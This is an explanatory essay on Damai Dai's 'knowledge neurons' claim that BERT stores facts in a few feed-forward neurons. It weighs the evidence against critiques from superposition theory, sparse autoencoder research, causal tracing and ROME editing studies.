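# Damai Dai's knowledge neurons and the dispute with superposition and sparse autoencoders

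## What Dai and colleagues claimed about neurons and facts

A language model can complete the sentence "The capital of Ireland is ..." without looking anything up, so its trained weights must carry the answer. Interpretability researchers, who study how models work internally, have tried to find out where. One candidate is the neuron, a unit inside the model that takes on one number, its activation, for each piece of text the model processes. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, reported that they could trace a model's expression of a fact to about four neurons, which they named knowledge neurons. Damai Dai was then at Peking University and did the work as an intern at Microsoft Research.

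The dispute that followed is about whether a single neuron is the right unit for locating a fact. Some researchers object that neurons usually respond to several unrelated things, because networks represent more features than they have dimensions. This theory, called superposition, is older than Dai's paper, but researchers only worked it out in detail in 2022, after the paper first appeared. Others object that recalling a fact is a process that runs through many layers and has no single location. Both objections depend on exactly what Dai and colleagues measured.

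### The feed-forward layer as a memory

A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keeps a vector, or list of numbers, called the residual stream at each token position. The model is a stack of blocks, or layers, and each block updates the residual stream twice. First, attention moves information between positions, so the position where the answer will appear can receive information from the position of "Ireland". Then a feed-forward layer processes each position separately. Both steps add their output to the residual stream rather than overwriting it, so later layers can still use what an early layer added.

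The feed-forward layer is a short formula, here without its bias terms:

$$\text{FFN}(H) = \text{gelu}(HW_1)W_2$$

Each row of $H$ is the vector at one position. The matrix $W_1$ maps this vector into a wider hidden layer, whose units are the neurons. Gelu then leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones to about zero, and $W_2$ maps the result back to the original width. BERT-base, the Google model that Dai and colleagues studied, has vectors of 768 numbers and 12 blocks with 3,072 neurons in each feed-forward layer, or 36,864 neurons in all.

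For a single position with vector $x$, the same formula is a sum over neurons:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_i \text{gelu}(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Here $k_i$ is a column of $W_1$ and $v_i$ is a row of $W_2$. Neuron $i$ compares $x$ with $k_i$, and the better the match, the more of $v_i$ it adds to the output. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed reading this as a memory, in which $k_i$ is a key that detects a pattern in the text and $v_i$ is the value stored under that key.

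Their evidence for this reading came from a 16-layer model. They sampled 160 keys and gave graduate students the 25 text fragments that activated each key most. The students found at least one recurring pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. In the lower layers these were mostly surface patterns, such as fragments ending in "substitutes". In the upper layers they were more often topics, such as television shows. The values in the upper layers were also weakly predictive. The word that a value vector favoured most was the next word in the key's top example up to 3.5% of the time, compared with 0.0004% by chance.

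Some of their other results fit less well with the idea that each fact is stored in one or a few neurons. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In at least about 68% of cases, the top-ranked word in the layer's total output was not the top-ranked word of any single neuron in it. The key-value formula is equally compatible with a table that has one entry per fact and a table in which every fact is a blend of hundreds of entries, so finding out how many neurons a given fact takes requires an experiment. Researchers still use the key-value reading. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) starts from the same formula with the bias terms put back.

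### How the method selects neurons

Dai and colleagues write each fact as a triplet of head entity, relation and tail entity, such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin). They turn the triplet into a sentence with the tail entity blanked out, and BERT, which was trained to fill in blanks, assigns a probability to every word that could go there. They use several differently worded templates for each relation, so each fact has several prompts.

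For each prompt, they then score the neurons by integrated gradients, a method that raises a quantity gradually from a baseline to its actual value and adds up the gradients on the way:

$$\text{Attr}(w_i^{(l)}) = \bar{w}_i^{(l)} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P_x(\alpha \bar{w}_i^{(l)})}{\partial w_i^{(l)}}\, d\alpha$$

Here $\bar{w}_i^{(l)}$ is the activation of neuron $i$ in layer $l$ on prompt $x$, and $P_x(v)$ is the probability of the correct answer with that neuron's activation fixed at $v$. Dai and colleagues approximate the integral with a sum over 20 steps.

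For each prompt, Dai and colleagues then keep the neurons that score more than 0.2 times the top score on that prompt. Because this cutoff is relative, the method selects some neurons even when none matters much.

The last step filters neurons across paraphrases, because some high-scoring neurons may relate to syntax or to a particular word in the prompt. Dai and colleagues assume that such neurons change with the wording, while the neurons for the fact itself stay the same, so they keep only neurons that score highly in more than a certain share of a fact's prompts. The share starts at 70%, and for each relation they raise or lower it in steps of five percentage points until the average number of neurons per fact is between two and five. The reported average of about four neurons per fact therefore depends partly on this target range and does not measure how many neurons BERT uses for a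 fact.

The method also examines neurons only at the masked position, where BERT predicts the answer. It can't select a neuron that acts at the position of "Ireland", however much the answer depends on it, and it can't select any part of the attention layers.

### What the score measures

A made-up case shows what the formula computes. Suppose a neuron has activation 2 on some prompt. Suppose also that when one fixes its activation at $v$ and lets the rest of the model run as usual, the probability of "Dublin" is $0.10 + 0.05v^2$. With the neuron at its actual value of 2, the probability is 0.30. With the neuron at zero, it is 0.10. The gradient at $v$ is $0.1v$, so the attribution score is

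$$2\int_0^1 0.1 \cdot 2\alpha \, d\alpha = 0.20,$$

which is exactly the drop from 0.30 to 0.10. (The 20-step sum gives 0.21.) Nothing here depends on the particular curve I have supposed, since adding up a slope between two points always gives the difference in height between them.

As printed, then, the score is an ablation result, the drop in the answer's probability when that neuron alone is set to zero. This matters for the paper's best-known experiment, in which Dai and colleagues set the selected neurons to zero and check whether the answer's probability falls. We should expect it to fall, because they selected the neurons for having roughly that effect. The test can still be informative, because it zeroes several neurons at once and their effects need not add up.

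Dai and colleagues presumably departed from the method as printed by scaling many neurons together, perhaps a layer at a time. They report that finding the neurons for a fact with nine prompts takes 13.3 seconds on average. Treating each of BERT's 36,864 neurons separately, in 20 steps, would take more than 6.6 million gradient computations per fact, far too many for that time. If they did scale neurons in groups, the scores within a group add up to the drop from zeroing the whole group, and a single neuron's score only approximates the effect of ablating that neuron alone. Even so, the suppression test remains close to the rule used to select the neurons.

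### Results in BERT

Dai and colleagues took their facts from ParaRel, a dataset of expert-written paraphrases. After they dropped relations with fewer than four templates, 34 relations, 27,738 facts and 253,448 prompts remained. For comparison, they ran the same procedure with a simpler score, the neuron's raw activation.

| | Attribution score | Raw activation |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
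| Neurons shared by two facts of the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Neurons shared by two facts of different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Change in the answer's probability, neurons set to zero | −29.03% | −1.47% |
| Change in the answer's probability, activations doubled | +31.17% | −1.27% |
| Average activation, web text with head and tail entity | 0.485 | 2.472 |
| Average activation, web text with head entity only | 0.019 | 2.312 |
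| Average activation, random text | −0.018 | 2.244 |

Most of the selected neurons are in the top layers. The method measures neurons only at the masked position, so this result shows in which layers the answer forms at that position, but not what earlier layers did elsewhere in the sentence.

Facts with different relations share almost no neurons, so the method does not simply return the same highly active neurons for every fact. But two facts with the same relation share 1.23 neurons on average, close to a third of each fact's set. Some of the neurons for Ireland's capital therefore probably relate to capitals in general rather than to Dublin.

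The percentages for suppression and doubling are relative changes. A fall of 29% would lower an answer's probability from 0.60 to about 0.43, and it may well still be the top answer. The comparison with raw activation is also weaker than it looks, because the attribution score picks neurons for their effect on the answer, and a very active neuron can have none. Doubling is a slightly better test than zeroing, since it raises activations beyond the range the score covers.

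The web-text experiment depends less on how the neurons were selected, because Dai and colleagues selected them with template sentences and then tested them on new texts. They used Bing to collect 210,217 texts containing both the head and the tail entity of a fact, and 266,020 texts for which they required only the head entity. They masked the tail entity in the first group and random words in the second, and added a third group of random prompts. The neurons were far more active on the first group than on the other two.

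This comparison has a confound, because the missing word is the tail entity in the first group but can be any word in the second. A neuron that fires whenever the missing word is a city, or "Dublin" in particular, would produce the same gap even if it had nothing to do with the fact. The paper's example sentences help a little, because they all contain both entities. For Ireland's capital, the neurons averaged 6.36 on a sentence about a trip to "Dublin, the capital and largest city of Ireland", and −0.30 on one that mentions enjoying Dublin but never says it is the capital. That fits a response to the relation, but the paper shows such sentences for only three facts.

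### Changing and erasing facts

The editing trials go further from the selection rule, because they change what a neuron writes out. To replace a tail entity $t$ with another entity $t'$ of the same type, Dai and colleagues take the fact's knowledge neurons, drop those that 10% or more of the relation's other facts share, and alter the value vectors of the rest:

$$v_i \leftarrow v_i - \mathbf{t} + 8\mathbf{t}'$$

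The bold letters are the word embeddings of the two entities, the vectors the model uses to represent those words. Dai and colleagues tried this edit on ten facts per relation. The new entity became BERT's top answer in 34.4% of cases, compared with 0% when they edited the same number of random neurons. The old answer changed in 48.5% of cases, compared with 4.7% for random neurons, so in about one case in seven the edit replaced the old answer with something other than the intended one.

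Editing a handful of neurons succeeded a third of the time, which is a real effect, but random neurons are an easy control. A random neuron may hardly be active on the prompt, so changing its value vector would have little effect. Editing highly active neurons with low attribution scores would have been a harder comparison, but Dai and colleagues don't report one.

To erase a whole relation, Dai and colleagues collected the knowledge neurons of all its facts, took the 20 that occurred most often, and set their value vectors to zero. They measured the result in perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among, so higher perplexity means worse recall.

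| Erased relation | Perplexity on that relation | Perplexity on other relations |
|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450.0 → 2,996.0 | 120.3 → 121.6 |
| Country of citizenship | 28.0 → 38.3 | 143.6 → 149.5 |
| Occupation | 2,279.0 → 5,202.0 | 120.1 → 125.3 |
| Work location | 58.0 → 140.0 | 138.0 → 151.9 |

The damage is selective in all four cases. For place of birth and occupation, however, BERT's perplexity was above 1,000 before any neurons were erased, so it was already predicting the answers poorly. Work location is the most convincing case, but it is also the one in which erasure did the most damage to other relations. The trial is also better evidence about relations than about single facts, because it removes the neurons that many facts have in common.

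### The claim and its stronger version

Dai and colleagues state their conclusions cautiously. They describe the work as "preliminary studies" and the editing trials as a proof of concept. They usually say that knowledge neurons "express" a fact, and they report a positive correlation between the neurons' activation and that expression. They present the idea that feed-forward layers *store* facts as a hypothesis, although the abstract also describes the work as a study of how models store knowledge, which gives some basis for the stronger reading.

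Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only fill-in-the-blank prompts with one-word answers, while a model can express knowledge less directly. They leave open whether a model can use the same stored knowledge for reasoning. They also say the interactions between knowledge neurons remain underexplored, which is an important gap if a fact depends on many neurons acting together.

Later authors often state the claim without the hedges, and critics have mostly attacked this version. In *Cracking Factual Knowledge*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) describe a "knowledge neuron theory", which they summarise as the view that facts are stored in the neurons of feed-forward layers. They complicate this view by proposing that different sets of neurons can store the same fact, and that each set also helps to store other facts. *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* even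 describes neurons as proven "fundamental units for storing knowledge".

Two of Dai's later papers corrected facts by adding neurons to a model. Dai, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Knowledge Bank for Pretrained Transformers*, restate the earlier result as a finding that feed-forward layers store facts "in a memory-like manner". They attached 3,072 extra neurons to the last feed-forward layer in the decoder of another model, T5, and trained only the new neurons, using Wikipedia text. By editing one value vector per question, they corrected 98.5% of 67 wrong answers and disturbed 2.7% of other answers. The success rate was much higher than the 34.4% in BERT, but the edited neurons had been added to hold facts, so the result doesn't show that the original neurons work that way. Dong, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating Factual Knowledge in Pretrained Language Models*, also corrected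 false facts by adding neurons, and left the original ones unchanged.

Dai then worked at the Chinese company DeepSeek on mixture-of-experts models, which replace a feed-forward layer with many separate ones, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. In *DeepSeekMoE*, Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024) cite the knowledge-neuron paper once, to explain why a model with so many feed-forward parameters does well on tests of knowledge. Their unit of analysis is the expert. They worry that a model with few experts will crowd very different kinds of knowledge into each one, so they divide the experts more finely.

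The latest statement is in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, January 2026), which Dai co-authored. It describes knowledge neurons as "responsible for storing distinct facts", but also argues that transformers have no built-in way to look up knowledge and have to imitate lookup through computation. Its example is a model that needs about six layers to get from "Wales" to "Diana, Princess of Wales". Both claims can be true if the model takes several layers to recognise the subject and particular neurons then supply the fact about it, but the neurons would then be only one part of how the model gets from question to answer. Neither of the DeepSeek papers discusses superposition.

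## Superposition and the case for learned features

Dai's method scores only neurons, so it would return a short list of neurons even if the model represented each fact as a pattern across hundreds of them. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, gave a reason to expect such patterns.

Features are properties of the input that a model represents, such as a text being in French. Elhage and colleagues take each feature to be a direction in activation space, the space of all possible settings of a layer's activations. This direction can be a single neuron or any fixed mixture of neurons. In superposition, there are more features than dimensions, so their directions can't all be at right angles, and one active feature makes others look slightly active. They call this interference.

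*Toy Models of Superposition* uses a working definition of a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. The paper describes this definition as slightly circular. On this view, a real network is a compressed imitation of a much larger one in which each feature would have its own neuron, so the theory does not treat neurons as the wrong unit in principle.

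### A toy model of superposition

The toy model squeezes a list of feature values $x$ into a smaller number of dimensions and then tries to recover it:

$$x' = \text{ReLU}(W^TWx + b)$$

Column $W_i$ is the direction for feature $i$. Multiplying $x$ by $W$ adds up the directions of the active features, and multiplying by $W^T$ compares the sum with each direction in turn. The bias $b$ shifts each reading by a constant, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Elhage and colleagues made each feature zero most of the time and otherwise gave it a random value between 0 and 1. They trained the model to minimise

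$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2,$$

where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$.

Without the ReLU, such a model does best by giving the most important features a dimension each and dropping the rest. Representing an extra feature would help with that feature, but the interference would do more harm than good. With the ReLU, negative interference causes no error when only one feature is active, and a negative bias can cancel small positive interference too.

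Suppose five features, A to E, have directions of length 1 in two dimensions, spaced 72 degrees apart like the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring directions overlap by 0.309 (the cosine of 72 degrees) and the others by −0.809. With a bias of −0.309, the readings are:

| Active features (value 1) | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.691 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
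| A and C | 0 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one feature is active, the output shows it a little weakly and shows no other feature. Trained models correct the weakness by lengthening the directions. With a length of about 1.2 and a bias of −0.447, a lone feature has an output of exactly 1. But when A and C are active together, the output shows neither of them and instead shows B, which is inactive.

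Whether this arrangement is worthwhile depends on how often features are active together. If each of five features is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active together in about 0.1% of inputs. If each is active 20% of the time, this rises to about 26%. Elhage and colleagues saw the same dependence when they trained a model on five features of varying importance. The model arranged all five in a pentagon when each was active 10% of the time, kept four in two opposite pairs at 20%, and kept only two when features were always active.

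Many features of language are much rarer than that. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models contain information about people with only a modest public presence, including some of the paper's authors, whose names presumably make up far less than one in a million tokens. Facts about such people are good candidates for superposition.

### From shared directions to polysemantic neurons

This toy model has no neurons in the relevant sense, because rotating its two-dimensional space would not change its outputs. In a feed-forward layer, the activation function acts on each neuron separately, which makes features somewhat more likely to line up with neurons. Elhage and colleagues therefore put a ReLU in the hidden layer as well, and trained a model with ten features and five neurons.

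When features were active at least half the time, each neuron represented one feature. As features became rarer, neurons began to share them, and when features were active less than about 4% of the time, each one corresponded to a pair of neurons. Five neurons form ten pairs, so each neuron takes part in four features. Each neuron is therefore polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated things, but the pair still identifies the feature.

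In another experiment, the model had to compute the absolute values of 100 features with only 40 neurons. At intermediate levels of sparsity, the most important features tended to have their own neurons, while less important ones shared. Many neurons also responded most strongly to one feature and more weakly to others. Geva's evidence for the key-value reading came from the 25 texts that activated each neuron most. Because such texts may reflect only a neuron's main feature, they can make the neuron look more specialised than it is.

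Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. A layer with fewer features than neurons could represent each feature along a direction that involves all the neurons. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes another cause. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of text, each with its own next word, and one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires for only one kind, the average prediction loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3$, or about 0.82. If it fires for two kinds, the loss is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron. Bricken and colleagues also trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and still found polysemantic neurons.

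Elhage and colleagues expected superposition, and the mixture of specialised and polysemantic neurons, to carry over to real models. They were much less sure that the geometry, such as the pentagons, would. Their evidence was indirect, since it was only that real networks contain both kinds of neuron, often in the same layer, as the theory predicts. They could not check the theory directly because no one had a list of the features in a real model.

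### How many facts share a neuron

Dai's published figures of 27,738 facts and 4.13 neurons per fact give about 114,600 fact-neuron pairings. BERT-base has 36,864 neurons, so even if the pairings were spread equally, each neuron would be paired with about three facts. This is a rough calculation that neither paper makes.

The overlaps Dai reported suggest that facts are spread very unevenly across neurons. If the 34 relations are about equally large, each fact shares an average of 1.23 neurons with each of the roughly 815 other facts that have the same relation, and 0.09 with each of the roughly 26,900 that have a different one. A typical neuron on one fact's list would then also be on the lists of about 800 other facts, most of them with a different relation. A few very common neurons may account for much of this overlap. They need not be polysemantic, since a neuron that fires whenever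 the missing word is a country would be useful for several relations.

None of this refutes Dai, because there are about $8 \times 10^{16}$ ways to choose four neurons from 36,864, so each fact could have its own combination even if no neuron were exclusive to one fact. But such a code is already distributed. The combination identifies the fact, and a researcher can't tell from one neuron alone which fact it is helping to express.

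### Evidence from language models

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for superposition in seven Pythia language models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained simple classifiers, called sparse probes, to detect a feature from the activations of only a few neurons. The features included 21 compound words, such as "social security", whose meaning differs from that of their parts.

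Many single neurons that seemed to detect a compound word almost perfectly also fired for a huge variety of unrelated word sequences when tested on a much wider range of text. The summed activations of three such neurons still separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other word combination in the data. Compound words suit superposition especially well because two different ones can't end at the same token, so they never coincide.

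This weakens one of Dai's results. On average, knowledge neurons were nearly inactive on random text, but an average can hide rare bursts of activity. Gurnee and colleagues warn that random samples and summary statistics will probably miss a neuron's response to a feature that is rare enough. A knowledge neuron could therefore respond to many unrelated things without Dai's comparison showing it.

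Gurnee and colleagues found stronger evidence for single-feature neurons in the middle layers, where some neurons seemed to respond only to French, only to code in the programming language Go, or only to US patent documents. Setting the French neuron to zero in the smallest model raised its loss on French text by 8% and barely affected other text. In the largest model, zeroing one French neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. Gurnee and colleagues stress that it is hard to prove a neuron responds to only one thing.

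They point out that when several neurons together detect something that none detects alone, the cause may be superposition or composition. In composition, each neuron has a clear meaning of its own. For example, a model could represent a living female soccer player with three specialised neurons, for "living", "female" and "plays soccer". Dai's groups of four could work the same way, with one neuron for capitals, one for Ireland and so on, so the size of a group doesn't show which explanation is right.

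The most detailed attempt to explain factual recall neuron by neuron was Google DeepMind's *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023). It studied how the language model Pythia 2.8B recalls whether each of 1,500 athletes plays baseball, basketball or American football. For a name like Michael Jordan, the model has to look up the full name, because neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" alone determines the sport.

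The Google DeepMind team first simplified the model to three steps. Early attention layers bring the tokens of the name together at its last token. Five feed-forward layers then look up the sport, and a later attention head (one of several units in an attention layer) reads it out. When the team replaced the readout with a fixed linear formula, accuracy was 98% on athletes whose sport the full model knew. With the rest of the simplifications, it was about 85%. The team still had to explain what the neurons in the five feed-forward layers did.

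Their simplest hypothesis was that individual neurons recognise whole names. A neuron can do this if it fires only when both "Michael" and "Jordan" are present, and it could then write out everything the model knows about Jordan. Google DeepMind tested three predictions of this hypothesis, and all failed:

- The five layers should work independently, but cutting the connections between them did substantial damage.
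- The same neurons should matter for every fact about Jordan. Across nine facts, the neurons that mattered for one fact were mostly not the ones that mattered for another.
- The neurons that feed the readout should do the combining of first name and surname themselves. For the median neuron, its own activation function contributed only about 23% of this effect, and earlier layers had done the rest.

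The result about Jordan counts against neurons for whole people, but it is compatible with Dai's view that different facts have different neurons.

The team then tested a two-stage hypothesis, in which early layers scramble each name into a code unrelated to the codes for similar names, and later layers look up the code. The strict version failed too, because information about the sport built up gradually through the supposed scrambling layers. They thought a looser version might be partly true but found it very hard to test.

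They did find one striking neuron, which was more active for baseball players than for other athletes. Holding it at its average value raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, roughly equivalent to lowering the probability of the right answer from 0.85 to 0.75. Setting it to zero, as Dai did with knowledge neurons, raised the loss to 0.559, so how important the neuron seemed depended heavily on the choice of ablation. It also fired on apparently unrelated text, such as "External" in "External Links". The post describes the ambitious version of the project as having "mostly failed". Although this neuron had a real effect on a whole category of facts, they found no set of neurons that accounted for the lookup.

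### How sparse autoencoders find features

If features are mixtures of neurons, a researcher needs some way to find the mixtures. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns them from a large sample of a model's activations. Its encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a long list of feature activations, and its decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from them:

$$f_i = \text{ReLU}(e_i \cdot (x - b) + c_i), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

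Here $e_i$ is the pattern that switches on feature $i$, $d_i$ is the direction the feature stands for, and $b$ and $c_i$ are biases. Training minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second penalises feature activations, so the SAE learns to reconstruct each input from few features, and a larger $\lambda$ makes it use fewer. The directions $d_i$ have a fixed length because the SAE could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the activations smaller.

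These equations closely resemble those of a feed-forward layer, with $e_i$ as the key and $d_i$ as the value. But an SAE can have many more units than the layer it analyses, and the penalty keeps most of them inactive. Bricken and colleagues, also at Anthropic, preferred the SAE to more powerful methods partly because those methods might extract features that the model itself could not use.

"Towards Monosemanticity" applied SAEs to a one-layer language model with 512 neurons and focused on an SAE with 4,096 features. One author then scored features and neurons on how well a simple explanation fitted them, without knowing which were which. He saw examples from the whole range of activations, not just the strongest. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that he could not form a hypothesis.

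One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. No neuron matched the feature. The neuron that tracked it most closely responded to a mixture of non-English languages, and the feature's direction drew substantially on at least 27 neurons.

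Features were also more reproducible than neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained a second model that differed only in its random starting point and looked for the closest counterpart of each feature and neuron. The median correlation was 0.72 for features and 0.46 for neurons.

This is strong evidence that neurons were a worse unit of analysis than learned features in that model. But the model was tiny, and the features examined most closely were for scripts and formats, such as DNA sequences, rather than facts about people or places. Later researchers compared neurons with learned features in larger models.

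### Objections to learned features

SAEs never reconstruct activations perfectly. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's version, the model kept 79% of the benefit the layer gave its predictions. With an SAE of 131,072 features, it kept 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues expect the rest to involve a long tail of features, so each further gain requires more features. This could be a serious gap for factual recall. A fact about an obscure person hardly affects the average loss, so an SAE could miss it and still score well.

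The features also depend on the size of the SAE. In an SAE with 512 features, Bricken and colleagues found one for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. In one with 4,096, they found three, which responded mainly to letters, digits and encoded ordinary text respectively. They called this feature splitting and conjectured that there is an ideal set of features, which small SAEs summarise and larger ones approach.

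Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested that hope in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They define canonical units as a unique and complete set of features, none of which divides into simpler ones. They trained eight SAEs of different sizes on GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, and also used two existing SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 2B.

One test of SAE completeness moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some features made the reconstruction worse, because the small SAE already represented the same information. Others improved it, because they carried information the small SAE had missed entirely. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure".

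Larger SAEs have a different problem, which is that they can learn combinations of features instead of the simpler features themselves. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can learn six features and represent a blue square with two of them, "blue" and "square". A larger one can learn all nine combinations and represent the blue square with just one. The activity penalty favours the nine combinations, even though the six simpler features describe the model better.

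To see whether this happens in practice, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the feature directions of an SAE with 49,152 features. The second SAE broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of such parts, a language model picked the right original feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

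However, the parts explained only about 55% of the variance in the original directions. The remaining 45% could matter a good deal for facts, since "famous German scientist" describes Max Planck as well as Einstein. A feature can be partly made of simpler ones and still carry its own information.

Leask and colleagues also regard neurons as inadequate units, so their finding doesn't support a return to neurons. But a critic of Dai can't simply point to SAE features as the natural units that neurons fail to match. Leask and colleagues recommend trying SAEs of several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task, so the number of features involved in a fact depends partly on the researcher's choice, much as Dai's average of four neurons depended on a target range. They studied only two models and no very large SAEs, and they remain uncertain whether canonical units exist.

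## Whether influence on an answer shows where a fact is stored

Finding a better unit than the neuron would not by itself show where a model stores a fact. Dai and colleagues found that changing certain neurons changes the model's answer. Critics reply that this does not show that those neurons store the fact, because recall takes many steps and interfering with any necessary step will change the answer, whether or not that step holds the fact.

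### Recall in stages

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, described factual recall in three stages. They studied GPT-J and the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, using about 1,200 prompts that each model completes correctly. Unlike BERT, these models predict the next token, and each position can draw only on earlier ones. To complete "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple", the model has to identify the company at "Music" and produce the answer at "by".

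In the first stage, the model adds related information to its representation of the subject. Geva and colleagues took the residual stream at the subject's last token and converted it into words with the model's output step. For "Iron Man", the top words in GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". In the later layers, close to half of the top 50 words also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Zeroing the output of ten consecutive early feed-forward layers at this position cut that share by about 88%, while zeroing attention cut it by less than 30%.

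In the second stage, information about the relation moves to the last position. The researchers tested this by stopping the last position from attending to other words, a few layers at a time. Blocking the words outside the subject lowered the answer's probability by 35% to 45%, and blocking the subject lowered it by up to 60%. Blocking the subject had its effect in later layers than blocking the other words, so the relation seems to arrive first.

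Attention then extracts the answer from the enriched subject. For 68.2% of prompts in GPT-2, at least one attention layer's output at the last position favoured the model's eventual answer over every other word, compared with 31.3% for feed-forward layers. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's representation, so attention was not just copying the subject's most prominent word. In 30.2% of these extractions, Geva and colleagues also found an attention head whose weights linked the subject to the answer, so attention layers may hold some facts themselves.

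This account still includes feed-forward memory, and Geva and colleagues describe the enrichment result as consistent with the key-value reading. But in this account much of the memory is in early layers at the subject's position, and Dai's method examines only the answer's position. The neurons that method selects are mostly in the top layers and could be acting after the model has retrieved the fact. It is uncertain whether BERT works this way, since it reads in both directions and Geva and colleagues did not study it.

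### What a successful edit shows

Editing may be no better than ablation as evidence of where a fact is stored. If a researcher rewrites one part of a model and the model then gives a new answer, the old answer was not necessarily stored in that part.

The best-known test case is ROME, an editing method that Meng and colleagues published in 2022. They used causal tracing to choose where to edit. Causal tracing adds noise to the subject's word embeddings until the model loses the answer, then restores the original activations in one place and measures how much of the answer's probability returns. ROME rewrites the output weights of a single feed-forward layer, by default layer 6 in GPT-J.

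Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether edits work better in the layers where tracing locates a fact. Across 652 facts in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero in most layers. One reason may be that the editing method, ROME, had an average score above 96% in every layer tested except the last, leaving little variation for tracing to explain. But they repeated the comparison with other editing methods and goals, including erasing facts, and tracing never explained more than a further 3.2% of the variation in success. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information the model gathers in others.

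A successful edit therefore shows that one can write a new answer at that place, but not that the old answer was stored there. This weakens the editing evidence for knowledge neurons too, although Hase and colleagues tested methods that locate facts in whole layers and did not test Dai's attribution scores.

Editing knowledge neurons is also much less reliable than editing with ROME. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, cite tests by Yao and colleagues in which these edits succeeded in 1.66% of cases with GPT-J and 47.86% with T5-XL, both on the same dataset.

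ROME's edits are narrow. Niu and colleagues used ROME to make GPT-2 XL name Rome as the capital of Canada, but the model still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After they edited it to name a lawyer instead of a dentist as the person who treats a toothache, it still named a dentist for "tooth pain". They conclude that feed-forward layers hold "token expression patterns" and not knowledge.

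That conclusion depends on a demanding idea of knowledge. A telephone directory stores numbers even though it is nearly useless for finding a name from a number. A feed-forward layer could likewise store a link from "Canada" to "Ottawa" without storing the reverse link. The failed edits show that ROME changes much less than what a person would call knowing Canada's capital, but they don't show that the link from Canada to Ottawa is stored somewhere else.

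### What else the attribution method finds

Niu and colleagues also applied Dai's procedure to grammar. They looked for the neurons that lead BERT to choose "this" or "that" before a singular noun and "these" or "those" before a plural one, and found one neuron for the singular and one for the plural. The method selected the plural neuron for every noun paired with "these" or "those". It selected the singular neuron for 93% of nouns paired with "this" and 75% of those paired with "that". The method finds a similar number of neurons for facts, in similar layers.

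Zeroing the plural neuron also made BERT less likely to use "several" and "various", which were not used to find the neuron. It did the same for "scattered", which is not a plural word but often comes before plural nouns. Niu and colleagues take this as a sign that the neurons track which words tend to occur together. But suppression overturned few of BERT's predictions, at most 5.2% across the four sets of sentences they report.

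One layer can handle both grammar and facts, so finding grammar in neurons isn't evidence against finding facts there. But it shows that a neuron can pass Dai's tests without storing a fact. The paraphrase filter keeps any neuron that contributes to the answer under every paraphrase. Every way of asking for Ireland's capital calls for the name of a city, so a neuron that only makes city names more likely could pass. The small effect of suppressing neurons is evidence against the idea that a few neurons determine an answer, but it is compatible with a memory spread over many neurons in the same layers.

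Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, argues that knowledge neurons do something other than store facts. He studied the last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 Small and identified 27 of its 3,072 neurons as "routing" neurons. Some push predictions towards common words such as "the", and others suppress wrong candidates. He then scored the layer's neurons by integrated gradients on 20 factual prompts. On average, 7.3 of the top 20 neurons for a prompt were routing neurons, and eight routing neurons each ranked in the top 20 for 16 to 19 of the prompts. If the top neurons stored individual facts, they should have varied more from prompt to prompt.

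Balogh also zeroed the top 20 neurons for each prompt. The probability of the right answer rose by 8.0 percentage points on average. It rose for 17 prompts, barely changed for two and fell for one. He compares the neurons to road signs, which can redirect traffic without containing the destination.
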